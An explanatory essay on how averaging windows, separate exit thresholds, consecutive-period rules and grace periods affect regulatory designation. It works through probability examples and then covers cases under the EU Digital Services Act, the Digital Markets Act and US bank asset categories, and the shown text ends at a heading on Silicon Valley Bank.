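# Averaging windows, separate exit thresholds and grace periods in regulatory designation

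## Why status flips at a single line, and the four devices that prevent it

Threshold designation is a regulatory technique in which a law sets a threshold for a quantity, such as users, assets or employees, and any entity (a company, a bank, sometimes a country) that reaches it enters a category with extra obligations. Designation is the legal act, or the automatic rule, that places the entity in the category. The European Union sets a threshold for online platforms at 45 million users, and US banking rules set one at $100 billion in assets. Some categories bring benefits instead, such as lower tariffs on poor countries' exports, and entities lose those benefits when they leave.

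Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, a critical study of asset thresholds in US financial regulation, notes that supporters praise the thresholds as simple, transparent and easy to administer, but argues that they distort how firms behave and compete. A single threshold can also cause oscillation, in which an entity repeatedly gains and loses a regulatory status without changing in any way that matters to the regulator. This can happen to an entity near the threshold because its user numbers, assets or share price fluctuate while the threshold stays fixed.

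### What oscillation costs

An entity that enters a category usually has to spend money on compliance, such as a reporting system, an audit process or dedicated staff. If it leaves a year later, much of that money is wasted, and if it comes back it may have to pay again. The sums vary by regime but can be large. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) estimated that various US disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed firm 4.1% of its market value.

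*Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, points out that one volatile trading day can push a company into the heaviest reporting category, because the existing test uses a point-in-time measure, a value from one date. The agency concedes that such cases may be rare but considers the burden significant when they happen. It also repeats its earlier concern that frequent moves in and out of a category confuse companies and investors about a company's status. Investors also have a harder time comparing a company's disclosures from one year to the next, since what it discloses may change with its category.

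Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, illustrates the harm to people whom a rule protects. Eligibility depends partly on income, and researchers call the resulting exits and re-entries churning. *Duration and Continuity of Medicaid Enrollment Before the COVID-19 Pandemic* links these gaps in coverage to interrupted care and medication, more preventable hospital admissions and higher monthly costs per enrollee. The Commonwealth Fund's *Reducing Medicaid Churning* puts the administrative cost alone at $400 to $600 per enrollee. *US Coverage Changes During Medicaid Unwinding in 2023* cites earlier work in which one adult in five, and more than one child in three, re-entered within six months of leaving. These figures overstate what a better threshold could prevent, because many people drop out over paperwork at renewal rather than because their income crossed the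 line.

Bunching, an unusual concentration of entities just below a threshold, is a sign that some of them hold back, or adjust what they report, to avoid the duties that apply above it. Economists measure it by using entities well away from the threshold to estimate what the distribution would look like without manipulation, then counting the excess. The classic studies, according to *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), dealt with taxes. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found bunching in Colombian public purchasing. As estimated value rises, the number of purchases stays flat or falls smoothly until about 5% below the legal thresholds, then climbs steeply, and drops sharply just above them. In the last 5% below the small-purchase threshold, the excess made up 86% of all purchases. Ewens and colleagues also found bunching among US listed companies, at several limits on public float (the market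 value of the shares that outside investors hold). Where size fluctuates, as public float does, bunching makes oscillation more likely, because it puts more entities close enough to the threshold for a small movement to flip their status.

### The four devices

Rule-makers use four standard devices to prevent these problems. Averaging windows, separate exit thresholds and consecutive-period rules affect when an entity's status changes, while grace periods affect only when the consequences begin.

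An averaging window is the period over which measurements are averaged before being compared with the threshold. In a six-month average, one unusual month has a weight of one sixth. The threshold does not move, and the averaging applies equally to all entities, whether or not they already hold the status.

Under a rule with a separate exit threshold, an entity enters the category at the entry threshold and leaves it at the exit threshold, which is usually lower. A household thermostat works the same way. It might switch the heater on when the room falls below 18°C and off only when it passes 22°C, so at 20°C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature crossed last. This dependence of present status on past status is called hysteresis. It means that two companies of identical size can have different duties, which may seem unfair, but with a single threshold both would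 keep switching in and out of the category.

A consecutive-period rule requires an entity to meet the threshold in several successive periods before its status changes. One reading on the wrong side restarts the count. This is stricter than an average over the same periods. Readings of 96, 97, 95 and 116 average 101, which puts the entity above a threshold of 100, but they would not satisfy a four-period rule because only one of them is above 100. If the rule requires consecutive readings both to gain a status and to lose it, it also produces hysteresis, because an entity with mixed readings keeps the status it had. The SEC relies on this property in proposing to replace its separate exit threshold with a two-year test.

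A grace period is the time between a change of status and the date its duties, or its loss of benefits, take effect. It gives the entity time to prepare but does not stop the status from flipping, since the entity belongs to the category from the first day. Whether it spares an entity the consequences of a brief crossing depends on whether the rule lets an entity that falls back during the grace period escape the duties or still requires it to take them up when the date arrives.

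### One entity, four tests

Suppose an entity's true size is 98, just below the entry threshold of 100, so it does not belong in the category. "True size" means the steady level around which the readings scatter. The scatter may come from counting errors or from real but temporary swings, which are much the same for the regulator's purposes. Each reading equals 98 plus an independent random error from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of readings land between 93 and 103.

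The line lies (100 − 98) / 5 = 0.4 standard deviations above the entity's true size. A normal distribution has 34% of its mass beyond that point, so about one reading in three falls above the line. The entity's status changes whenever one reading falls above 100 and the next below, or the reverse, which has probability 2 × 0.345 × 0.655 = 0.45. With quarterly readings, the entity would keep changing category almost twice a year, even though its true size stayed the same.

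Averaging four readings partly cancels the errors and reduces the standard deviation to 5 / √4 = 2.5. The line is then (100 − 98) / 2.5 = 0.8 standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it falls to 21%. Because the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings, getting the chance down to about 5% would take averaging 16 readings.

Requiring four consecutive readings above 100 reduces mistaken entries far more. If the errors are independent, the probability that any particular set of four readings will all be above 100 is 0.345⁴ = 0.014, or 1.4%. Each new reading creates another chance of a mistaken entry, but the average wait for the first one is still about 107 readings, or nearly 27 years of quarterly data.

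A separate exit threshold does not change the chance of entering. If the entity enters on a single reading above 100 but leaves only on a reading below 90, its chance of entering is still about one in three at each reading. To leave, it needs an error below (90 − 98) / 5 = −1.6 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 5.5% at each reading. It therefore stays inside for about 18 readings on average and outside for about three. *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, by Adnan, Izadi and Chen, gives the general formula for a system of this kind. If p₁ is the chance of entering at each reading and p₂ the chance of leaving, the long-run share of time inside is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Here that is 0.345 / (0.345 + 0.055), or 86%.

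The results below are for the entity at 98 over a long period under each rule. The average is rolling, so it drops its oldest reading each time a new one arrives. The consecutive-period rule applies to leaving as well as entering.

| Rule | Share of time in the category | Share of readings at which status changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading, one line at 100 | 34% | 45% |
| Mean of the latest four readings, one line at 100 | 21% | 16% |
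| Four readings in a row to enter, four to leave | 11% | 1.7% |
| Single reading, enter above 100, leave below 90 | 86% | 9.5% |

All three devices reduce the flips, but they leave the entity with different statuses. Averaging and requiring consecutive periods keep it mostly outside the category, which is correct for its size. The exit threshold cuts the flips to about a fifth by keeping the entity in a category for which it is slightly too small. How much that matters depends on the duties the category imposes. If an entity at 98 poses nearly the same risk as one at 100, a regulator may reasonably prefer a steady status that is slightly wrong to one that keeps changing.

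The table omits grace periods because they change neither column. But suppose the rule uses single readings, duties begin at the third reading after the one that brought the entity in, and any reading below 100 in the meantime cancels them. The duties then take effect only after four readings in a row above the line, so the arithmetic is the same as for the consecutive-period rule. The entity's legal status still flips at 45% of readings, and a cautious company would start preparing each time it was brought in.

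### Readings that move together

The example overstates the benefit of averaging because it assumes that each month's error is independent of the one before. Real fluctuations tend to last. A rising stock market or a popular new feature raises the figures for several months in a row, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring readings, 0.25 between readings two apart, and 0.125 between those three apart. The variance of a mean of four independent readings is 25 / 4 = 6.25. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + 2 × (¾ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.125), which is about 2.06. The standard deviation of the mean rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and the chance of a mistaken result from 21% to 29%. If the three correlations are instead 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, the chance is 32%, hardly better than the 34% for a single reading. Correlation also makes consecutive-period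 rules less reliable. When neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, two in a row exceed the line 19% of the time, against 12% when they are independent.

Industrial quality control has the same problem. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) tested a monitoring chart designed to give an average of one false alarm per 370 independent readings. When the readings were correlated, false alarms became markedly more frequent as the correlation grew. A regulator can recover some of the lost benefit by spacing readings further apart or by lengthening the window to span several of the swings, but both take time.

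### The price in delay

So far, the entity's true size has been constant. When it changes, every device delays the response. The lag is the time between the true value crossing the threshold and the rule registering or acting on the change.

A mistaken designation includes an entity whose true size is below the line. Statisticians call this a Type I error, and engineers call it a false alarm. A missed designation leaves out an entity whose true size is above the line, which is a Type II error or missed alarm. A late designation is a missed designation that the rule eventually corrects.

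Suppose the entity grows from 98 to 104 and stays there. A single reading now exceeds 100 with probability 79%, so a one-reading rule designates the entity after 1.3 readings on average. However, 21% of later readings fall below the line and leave the entity wrongly undesignated. Under the four-reading average, readings from when the entity was at 98 keep the average low at first. The chance that the average exceeds 100 is 42% at the first new reading, 66% at the second, 84% at the third and 95% at the fourth. Averaging therefore misses more designations than single readings do at the first two readings but fewer from the third onwards, and it also produces fewer mistaken designations.

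The consecutive-period rule cannot respond before the fourth reading. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) describes the general trade-off for software that detects faults by tracking each robot's progress on its task. If a single test gives a false alarm with probability α, requiring K positive tests in a row reduces that probability to roughly α^K, provided the errors are nearly independent, but delays detection by at least K − 1 extra readings. The delay can be longer because, in the example, any reading below 100 restarts the count. The entity at 104 waits 7.5 readings on average, close to two years of quarterly data.

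A lower exit threshold delays exit instead of entry. Entry is as quick as with a single threshold, and once the entity at 104 is designated, only about 0.3% of its readings fall below 90, so the rule almost never releases an entity that should stay designated. But an entity that shrinks from 110 to 98 waits an average of 18 readings for release.

Factory and hospital alarms involve the same trade-off between false alarms and delay. Adnan, Izadi and Chen calculated the effect of requiring several successive readings before an industrial alarm sounds, and the same number before it clears. Moving from one reading to five cut false alarms from 25% to 1%, and missed alarms by the same amount, but raised the average delay from 0.2 readings to 7.7. In an example from Adnan's *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (2013), averaging over eight readings reduced false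 alarms from 39 to none and missed alarms from 263 to 31, but delayed the alarm by six seconds. In intensive care, a 14-second wait halved false alarms, according to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023). Changing the threshold does not avoid the trade-off, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the statistics, treats as fundamental. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay, and a lower one does the reverse.

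A six-second delay does little harm in most factories. For a regulator that takes annual readings, the delay lasts years, and the harm depends on how fast the measured quantity grows. If it grows 2% a year, it will still be close to the threshold when the designation changes, but if it doubles every few months, it will be many times past it.

The burden also falls on different people depending on the direction of the change. The SEC acknowledges this about its own two-year test. A company whose public float drops below the line for one year must keep providing full disclosure. Investors in a smaller company whose float rises above the line for one year don't get the fuller disclosure that a one-year test would have given them.

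## Six-month user averages in the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. They must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to some of their data. The law averages user numbers over six months, gives services four months before the duties apply, and lifts the duties only after a service has spent a full year below the threshold.

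### Quick to enter, slow to leave

Article 24(2) of the Digital Services Act requires every online platform and search engine to publish, at least once every six months, its average number of monthly active recipients in the EU over the past six months. The first figures were due by 17 February 2023. An active recipient, or user, of a platform is anyone who sees or supplies content there, with or without an account. For a search engine, it is anyone who enters a query and sees the results.

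A service with a published average above 45 million takes on the duties only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it by a formal decision under Article 33. The Commission can rely on the published average, an updated figure it has requested, or any other information it holds. If it uses either of the other two sources instead of the published average, it must give the provider 10 working days to comment. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider of the decision, and the first risk assessment is due by the same date.

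The Commission must end a service's designation once its average has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, and the duties stop four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The entry and exit thresholds are the same number. The hysteresis comes from time, because a single average at or above 45 million is enough for designation, while leaving takes a full year below it.

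The regulation does not specify how many published averages make up that year. Two consecutive half-yearly averages cover twelve months of use. But if the rolling average must stay below the threshold for twelve months, a service needs three published averages, for example in February, August and the following February, which together cover eighteen months of use.

The entity in the earlier example is 2% below the line, with about one reading in three above it. Under a single line with no further condition for leaving, it spends 34% of the time in the category and changes status at 45% of readings. If it leaves only after two consecutive readings below the line, it spends 57% of the time in the category and changes status at 30% of readings. If it leaves only after three, the figures are 72% and 19%. With half-yearly readings, the average stay in the category would be about two years if leaving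 takes two low readings and almost four if it takes three.

### ChatGPT search, from crossing to duties

OpenAI's ChatGPT shows how long designation can take for a fast-growing service. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) dates the launch of its web search feature to October 2024. OpenAI publishes average user numbers for that feature alone, excluding people who only chat with the model. The first two averages come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Lorente and Gardhouse, the fourth from Search Engine Journal and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

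| Period ending | Average monthly users in the EU | Multiple of the threshold | Doubling time since the previous average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 | – |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 | – |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 | 4 months |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 | 15 months |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 | 27 months |

The first average is a poor guide to growth because the feature launched only in the last month it covers. The others show very fast growth in 2025, then a marked slowdown.

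OpenAI has not published monthly figures, so the month in which the feature actually passed 45 million can only be estimated. The average rose by a factor of 2.92 between March and September 2025, which is 19.5% a month. If the monthly count had grown at that rate since October 2024, the counts from October to March would have been about 25, 30, 36, 43, 52 and 62 million, which average 41.3 million. On this estimate, the feature passed 45 million around the start of February 2025. A straight line through the same two averages puts the crossing about a month earlier. It is quite likely that the crossing came before the end of March, since the latest values of a growing quantity are above its average.

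The six-month average would have passed the threshold in mid-April 2025, about two months after the monthly count did. By then, the reporting period ending in March had closed with an average of 41.3 million, just short of the threshold, and the next period ran until the end of September. The new average of 120.4 million was public by 21 October, according to a post quoted by Travel Tomorrow. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives January 2027 as the compliance deadline.

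| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Early February 2025 (estimate) | Mid-April 2025 (estimate) | 2 months |
| Publication | Mid-April 2025 (estimate) | 21 October 2025 | 6 months |
| Legal assessment | 21 October 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 10 months |
| Grace period | 31 August 2026 | January 2027 | 4 months |

The total is nearly two years. The table understates the delay from averaging, which it shows as the shortest stage. If the law had used the latest month instead of a six-month average, the figure for March 2025 would have been around 62 million on the same estimate, and the half-yearly report for that spring would have shown ChatGPT search above the threshold. The two-month averaging lag pushed the crossing just past a reporting date, which added about six more months. With half-yearly reports, even a short averaging lag can cause the same delay for any service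 that crosses the threshold near the end of a reporting period.

Article 24(3) addresses the publication gap by letting the Commission or the national regulator ask a provider for an average updated to the day of the request. According to Recital 78, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, a user base may grow exponentially over a short time, and regulators should be able to demand more frequent reports to identify the right moment for designation. On the estimate above, a request at the start of May 2025 would have produced an average of about 49 million, giving the Commission a figure above the threshold more than five months before OpenAI published one.

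The longest stage was mostly about whether ChatGPT counts as a search engine, rather than how many users it has. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) called the numerical case unambiguous and said the difficulty was Article 3(j), under which a search engine must, at least in principle, cover the whole web. ChatGPT writes an answer from what it finds, whereas an ordinary search engine returns a list of links. The Commission confirmed in October 2025 that it was looking into the question. It was still doing so in April 2026, when a spokesman said that language models needed case-by-case analysis, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). Later that month OpenAI published the average of 159.1 million. Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026) expected the figure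 to revive the debate.

Lorente and Gardhouse argued that ChatGPT combines features of a search engine and a platform, since it also stores users' prompts and hosts custom versions of the model that users build. The Commission likewise called ChatGPT a hybrid service but designated it only as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that both OpenAI and the Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024, which makes the ten months harder to justify. But this was the first decision to put an AI assistant in the category, and the Commission had reason to expect a court challenge, since several earlier designations had led to one. Designating a second assistant of the same kind should take less time.

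It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, and that the decision doesn't appear to separate its functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. The duties would then protect more people than are counted in deciding when they start.

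### Services that fit an existing category

The Commission moved much faster where the legal category was clear. It designated its first 19 services in April 2023, about two months after the first user numbers were due. Two online marketplaces, Shein and Temu, followed in 2024. Shein, which had sold its own goods in several EU countries, opened to outside sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million users in February 2024. The Commission designated it on 26 April, according to the Commission's list of supervised services. Temu started its EU marketplace in April 2023 and was designated on 31 May 2024. By October 2024 it was reporting about 93.7 million users.

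Shein entered the category ten months after it opened its marketplace, Temu after 13 months, and ChatGPT after 22 months. The difference comes mostly from the legal assessment, which took two months for Shein. But even a quick decision can come late if the provider is already far above the threshold when it publishes its user average, as Shein was, at 2.4 times the threshold.

Shein may also have crossed the threshold without growing. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidance, *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients*, providers that sell their own goods alongside those of outside sellers should count every visitor to the shared site. When Shein opened its site to other sellers, its existing customers would have become users of a platform. Averaging does not help in such a case, because the change in the count comes from the service entering a category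 that the law covers.

WhatsApp's case resembles ChatGPT's more than Shein's. Its public channels meet the definition of a platform, but its messaging service does not. In February 2025 it reported 46.8 million users of those channels (Brussels Signal, 2025). The Commission designated it more than eleven months later, on 26 January 2026. The wait might have been long because the number was only 4% above the threshold, or because the service was again a hybrid.

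In November 2025 the European Commission had to report on how Article 33 was working. Its report, *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), concluded that the threshold was well calibrated and cited Temu and Shein as proof that designation is fast. It left the threshold at 45 million users. The law requires an adjustment only if the EU's population changes by at least 5%, or more than 20 million people, and the population had grown by 2.7 million since 2020.

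The review provides less evidence about the stability of designations. By the time of the review, the Commission had made 25 designations and ended one, and no service had lost its designation and then regained it. One would expect this from a rule that makes leaving slow, but the first duties had also applied for little more than two years. The Commission added that, because of generative AI, it might have to revisit its conclusions in an evaluation due by 17 November 2027.

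### Stripchat's release

Stripchat, a pornographic video site, is the only service to have lost its designation so far. The Commission designated it on 20 December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*, Stripchat had requested this, and the Commission found that its user average had been below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The extra duties ended four months after the decision.

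These dates show that the exit rule can keep a service near the threshold under the duties long after its user numbers fall below it. If the Commission notified the company on the day of each decision, the duties ran from about 20 April 2024 to 27 September 2025, a little over 17 months. The uninterrupted year below the threshold must have begun by 27 May 2024, so Stripchat was below it for at least 16 of the 17 months in which the duties applied. The four-month grace period delayed the start of the duties until Stripchat's numbers were about to fall or had already fallen, and then extended the duties past the decision to release it.

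After its release from designation, Stripchat still has to meet the general duties of online platforms, including those on protecting minors, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*. The national regulator in Cyprus supervises its compliance with these duties. The Commission also opened formal proceedings against Stripchat on the day of its release, and issued preliminary findings ten months later, in March 2026.

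Stripchat had challenged its original designation in court and continued the case after the designation ended. At a hearing in November 2025, it argued that new user data showed it should never have been designated, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*. The General Court, which hears such challenges first, gave judgment on 14 October 2026. InfoEUROPA's summary, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), indicates that the company still had a legal interest in the outcome, even though the designation had ended. But the court dismissed the action, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*. In February 2026, Stripchat's operator brought a separate case against the annual supervisory fee that designated services pay the Commission, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit over supervisory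 fee applicable to Stripchat under Digital Services Act*.

### Roblox and a small fall

Roblox, a platform on which people build and play each other's games, is the clearest example of a service close to the threshold. On its DSA help page, it reported 48 million EU users for the six months to 13 February 2026. By 2 March there were reports that the Commission might designate it, such as Newman (2026), *Roblox may be designated by European Commission*. When the Commission designated it on 31 August, the figure was 46.6 million. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, observes that only one designated service, the pornographic site XNXX, has a thinner margin. XNXX is listed at exactly 45 million, the minimum for designation.

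Roblox's average had fallen by 3% between the two reports. A further fall of more than 1.6 million users, or 3.4%, would put it below the threshold. Roblox warns that its numbers are estimates and that its methods may change, so a change in counting method alone could also put it below the threshold.

Suppose the next average, in early 2027, is 44 million. Roblox's duties will have just begun, and it will have had to complete its first risk assessment anyway, because Article 33 has no provision for cancelling a designation during the grace period. If the average then stays at 44 million and the Commission counts the year from that report, the Commission would end the designation in early 2028 and the duties would end around the middle of that year. A single average of 45 million in between would restart the count. A rival that had always had 44 million users would owe none of these duties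 during that time.

Without the one-year condition, though, the Commission could designate Roblox in one half-year and release it in the next, with a four-month delay each time. A steadier status seems worth the extra months of designation for a service that has lost 3% of its users.

The time the Commission takes to decide also unintentionally filters out brief crossings of the threshold. The law allows designation of a service that "has" 45 million users, so a provider that falls below that number before the decision can presumably argue that it no longer qualifies. Roblox had to stay above the threshold from February to August. This works like an informal consecutive-period rule on entry for a service hovering around the threshold, but only delays designation for one growing as fast as ChatGPT search did in 2025.

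### Errors that averaging does not remove

Averaging does not correct an error that recurs every month. If a website counts someone twice each month because she visits from both a phone and a laptop, the six-month average also counts her twice.

According to the Commission's non-binding guidance, providers should avoid double counting where possible, but the DSA does not authorise them to track people for this purpose. They may exclude bots they can identify. One passage is hard to reconcile with a monthly average, because it describes users as everyone who engaged with the service at least once in the previous six months. Someone who visits in only one of those months adds one user to that count, but only a sixth of a user to an average of six monthly counts. A service with many occasional visitors could therefore be above the threshold by the first method and below it by the second.

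The pornographic site XVideos shows how large the uncertainty can be. According to heise online's *Digital Services Act*, it reported 150 million EU users in 2023, 84 million in August 2024 and 31 million in February 2025. The operator explained that many visitors use private browsing, which had made an exact count impossible until recently. One explanation quoted by Brussels Signal was that repeat visits in private browsing would register as new visitors, so any estimate might have been off by a factor of three. Experts took this to mean that websites had considerable freedom to end up above or below 45 million.

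The Commission does not have to accept such a fall. In July 2026 its list still included XVideos, with 160 million users. For Pornhub and Stripchat, the list gives figures that the Commission determined itself, "above 45" and "below 45" respectively. The Commission's power to use other information limits what a provider can gain by undercounting its users, and under the one-year exit rule a single low report would not end its designation anyway.

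Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, took the counting problem to court. The Commission lists 74.5 million users for its retail business as a whole and 26.8 million for third-party content, so its status depends on which figure is used. Zalando argued, among other things, that the concept of an active user was too vague. It said each platform could apply its own method, so some would overestimate their users and others underestimate them, and platforms would not be treated equally.

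The General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025. Garot explains its reasoning in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*. A platform must count everyone exposed to the information it hosts, including people who have not registered, bought anything or accepted cookies. It may exclude accidental visits that led to no real exposure, and the court accepted that the minimum length of a visit could range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. The court was not concerned about overestimates, because designation depends on a threshold, not an exact number, but it considered underestimates contrary to the aims of the law.

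This works well for a service with 100 million users, which stays above the threshold even if its count is 50% too high. It is less convincing for a service whose true number is 44 million, because a 3% overestimate triggers the full set of duties and the exit rule then keeps them in place for more than a year. The court's approach and the exit rule both in effect favor mistaken designations over missed ones.

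Overestimates also affect the supervisory fee, which depends on the number of users. In cases brought by Meta and TikTok, the General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions because the Commission had set out its counting method in the wrong kind of legal act. Garot reads the three judgments together as requiring one method for all purposes, which would remove much of the discretion described above. Zalando has appealed, and so has the Commission in the two fee cases.

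### Three years in the Digital Markets Act

The DSA has a consecutive-period rule for leaving but not for entering, whereas the Digital Markets Act (DMA), its companion law on competition, puts the long wait before entry. The DMA imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The user threshold is again 45 million a month (Agence Europe, *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*, 2026). But a service has to meet it in each of the last three financial years, along with a minimum number of business users, before the law presumes that its position is entrenched and durable.

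The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act use different periods because they address different problems. A platform with 45 million users can spread illegal content in its first month at that size, so each month of delay leaves people exposed. But a company that attracts a large number of users and loses them a year later never had much power as a gatekeeper. The Digital Markets Act uses three years of figures to distinguish a lasting position from a temporary one, which makes some delay unavoidable.

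ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), arguing that the Commission had overestimated its position in Europe. The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024, as Agence Europe reported in *EU General Court rules that TikTok is ‘gatekeeper’ for purposes of DMA*. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger to the established platforms in 2018, but found that it had quickly consolidated its position even though its rivals had launched competing services. ByteDance was presumed to be a gatekeeper because it had been above the thresholds for three years, and TikTok's history as a newcomer was not enough to rebut that presumption.

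It is unclear whether AI services fall under the DMA. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the law covers search engines but doesn't list generative AI, and they no longer consider a gatekeeper designation far-fetched because the Commission now treats ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA.

A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that ChatGPT search could meet the DMA's user test at the end of 2027 at the earliest, almost three years after the estimated crossing. This assumes that the DMA count resembles the DSA count and that OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year. In 2024 ChatGPT search existed for only three months and was probably below 45 million users in all of them. It clearly qualified in 2025, because its users from April to September would give a full-year average of 60 million even if it had no users in the other six months. The three qualifying years would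 therefore be 2025, 2026 and 2027. The designation procedure and the time allowed for compliance would follow.

No service can keep doubling for that long. A service with 45 million users can grow only about tenfold before it reaches the entire population of the EU. At the pace of ChatGPT search in mid-2025, when it was doubling about every four months, that would take 13 months. After three qualifying years, a service's fast growth is over, and the test measures whether it has kept its users.

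A fast-growing service may become entrenched during those three years, while businesses adapt to it and competitors give up. The DMA partly addresses this risk by letting the Commission, after a market investigation, designate a company that does not meet the numerical test, including one that it expects to gain a lasting position in the near future. This avoids the wait, but the Commission has to make the case with evidence about the market, whereas under the three-year test the company would have had to disprove a presumption.

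## Four-quarter averages for US banks and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

A large US bank works out its own regulatory category at least once a quarter, from figures it already reports. Its duties follow automatically, without a formal decision like the one the European Commission took ten months to reach on ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank and the supervisor of companies that own banks, uses a four-quarter average to determine when a bank enters a category. Most of the duties begin a year or more after that. Silicon Valley Bank was subject to these rules as it grew between 2020 and its failure in March 2023, and its growth was so fast that each delay left it with duties meant for a much smaller bank.

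### The $100 billion category

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress directed the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards cover capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses), liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets that a bank needs when depositors withdraw) and stress tests (estimates of how a bank would fare in a severe downturn). In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply the standards to companies with $100 billion or more. The Fed used that power in *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), which created four categories of large bank.

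| Category | Entry test for a US bank holding company |
|---|---|
| I | Global systemic importance, under a separate method |
| II | Average assets of $700 billion, or $75 billion of average cross-border activity |
| III | Average assets of $250 billion, or an average of $75 billion in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Average assets of $100 billion, without meeting the tests for a higher category |

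The $75 billion alternatives apply only to companies that also have $100 billion in average assets. Short-term wholesale funding is money borrowed for short periods from financial markets and institutions, and this funding can disappear quickly in a crisis. CustomsMobile's *§ 252.2*, a copy of the federal regulation, defines the average over the four most recent calendar quarters.

Under eCFR's *§ 252.5 Categorization of banking organizations*, a continuously updated online copy of the rule, a bank stays in Category IV until its assets have been below $100 billion in each of the four most recent quarters. The exit rule tests each quarter separately, while the entry rule tests an average. As in the Digital Services Act, the entry and exit thresholds are the same number, and the hysteresis comes from how the rule uses the readings. A bank with quarters of $99, $100, $101 and $102 billion enters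 because its average is $100.5 billion. If its assets then fall to $96 billion and stay there, the average drops below the threshold after one quarter, to $99.75 billion, but the bank needs four quarters to leave.

The difference matters most for a bank whose size stays near the threshold. With a four-reading average and a single threshold at 100, the earlier entity with a true size of 98 stayed in the category for fewer than three readings at a time, on average. Under the Fed's exit test, it needs four consecutive readings below the threshold to leave the category. Each reading has a 0.655 probability of being below the threshold, so the average wait is about 13 readings, or a little over three years of quarterly data.

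The duties also start and stop on different schedules. According to eCFR's *§ 252.31 Applicability* (2019), a bank must meet the liquidity and risk-management requirements by the first day of the fifth quarter after its average reaches $100 billion. A bank that moves from one category to another has only until the second quarter after the change, presumably because it already has most of the systems it needs. The requirements end as soon as the bank has completed its four quarters below the threshold.

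### Why average assets, and what happened in 2020

A bank's assets on the last day of a quarter may not reflect its usual size. A corporate customer may deposit the proceeds of a share sale in the final week and spend them a month later, or the bank may buy a portfolio of loans that it intends to resell. Averaging dampens these swings. It also gives banks less reason to shrink temporarily before a reporting date, which is one reason the Fed now proposes more averaging in the capital surcharge on the largest banks.

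A four-quarter average smooths short swings in a bank's assets much better than swings that last more than a year, such as the one the pandemic produced. Emergency loans to small businesses and a surge in deposits enlarged bank balance sheets in 2020, and nobody knew how long the effect would last. If a bank's assets jump from $9.6 billion to $10.6 billion and stay there, the average after two quarters is (9.6 + 9.6 + 10.6 + 10.6) / 4 = $10.1 billion, and the bank has crossed a $10 billion threshold.

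The Fed and the other two federal banking agencies responded in November 2020 with a joint rule called *Temporary Asset Thresholds*. It allowed banks with less than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to keep using that year-end figure for various thresholds until the end of 2021. This fully protected banks against temporary surges during that period, but it also ignored lasting growth. The agencies limited that risk by confining the relief to small banks. The relief did not extend to the $100 billion category, and Silicon Valley Bank's parent, SVB Financial Group, was too large to qualify, with about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019.

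### SVB's assets and their average

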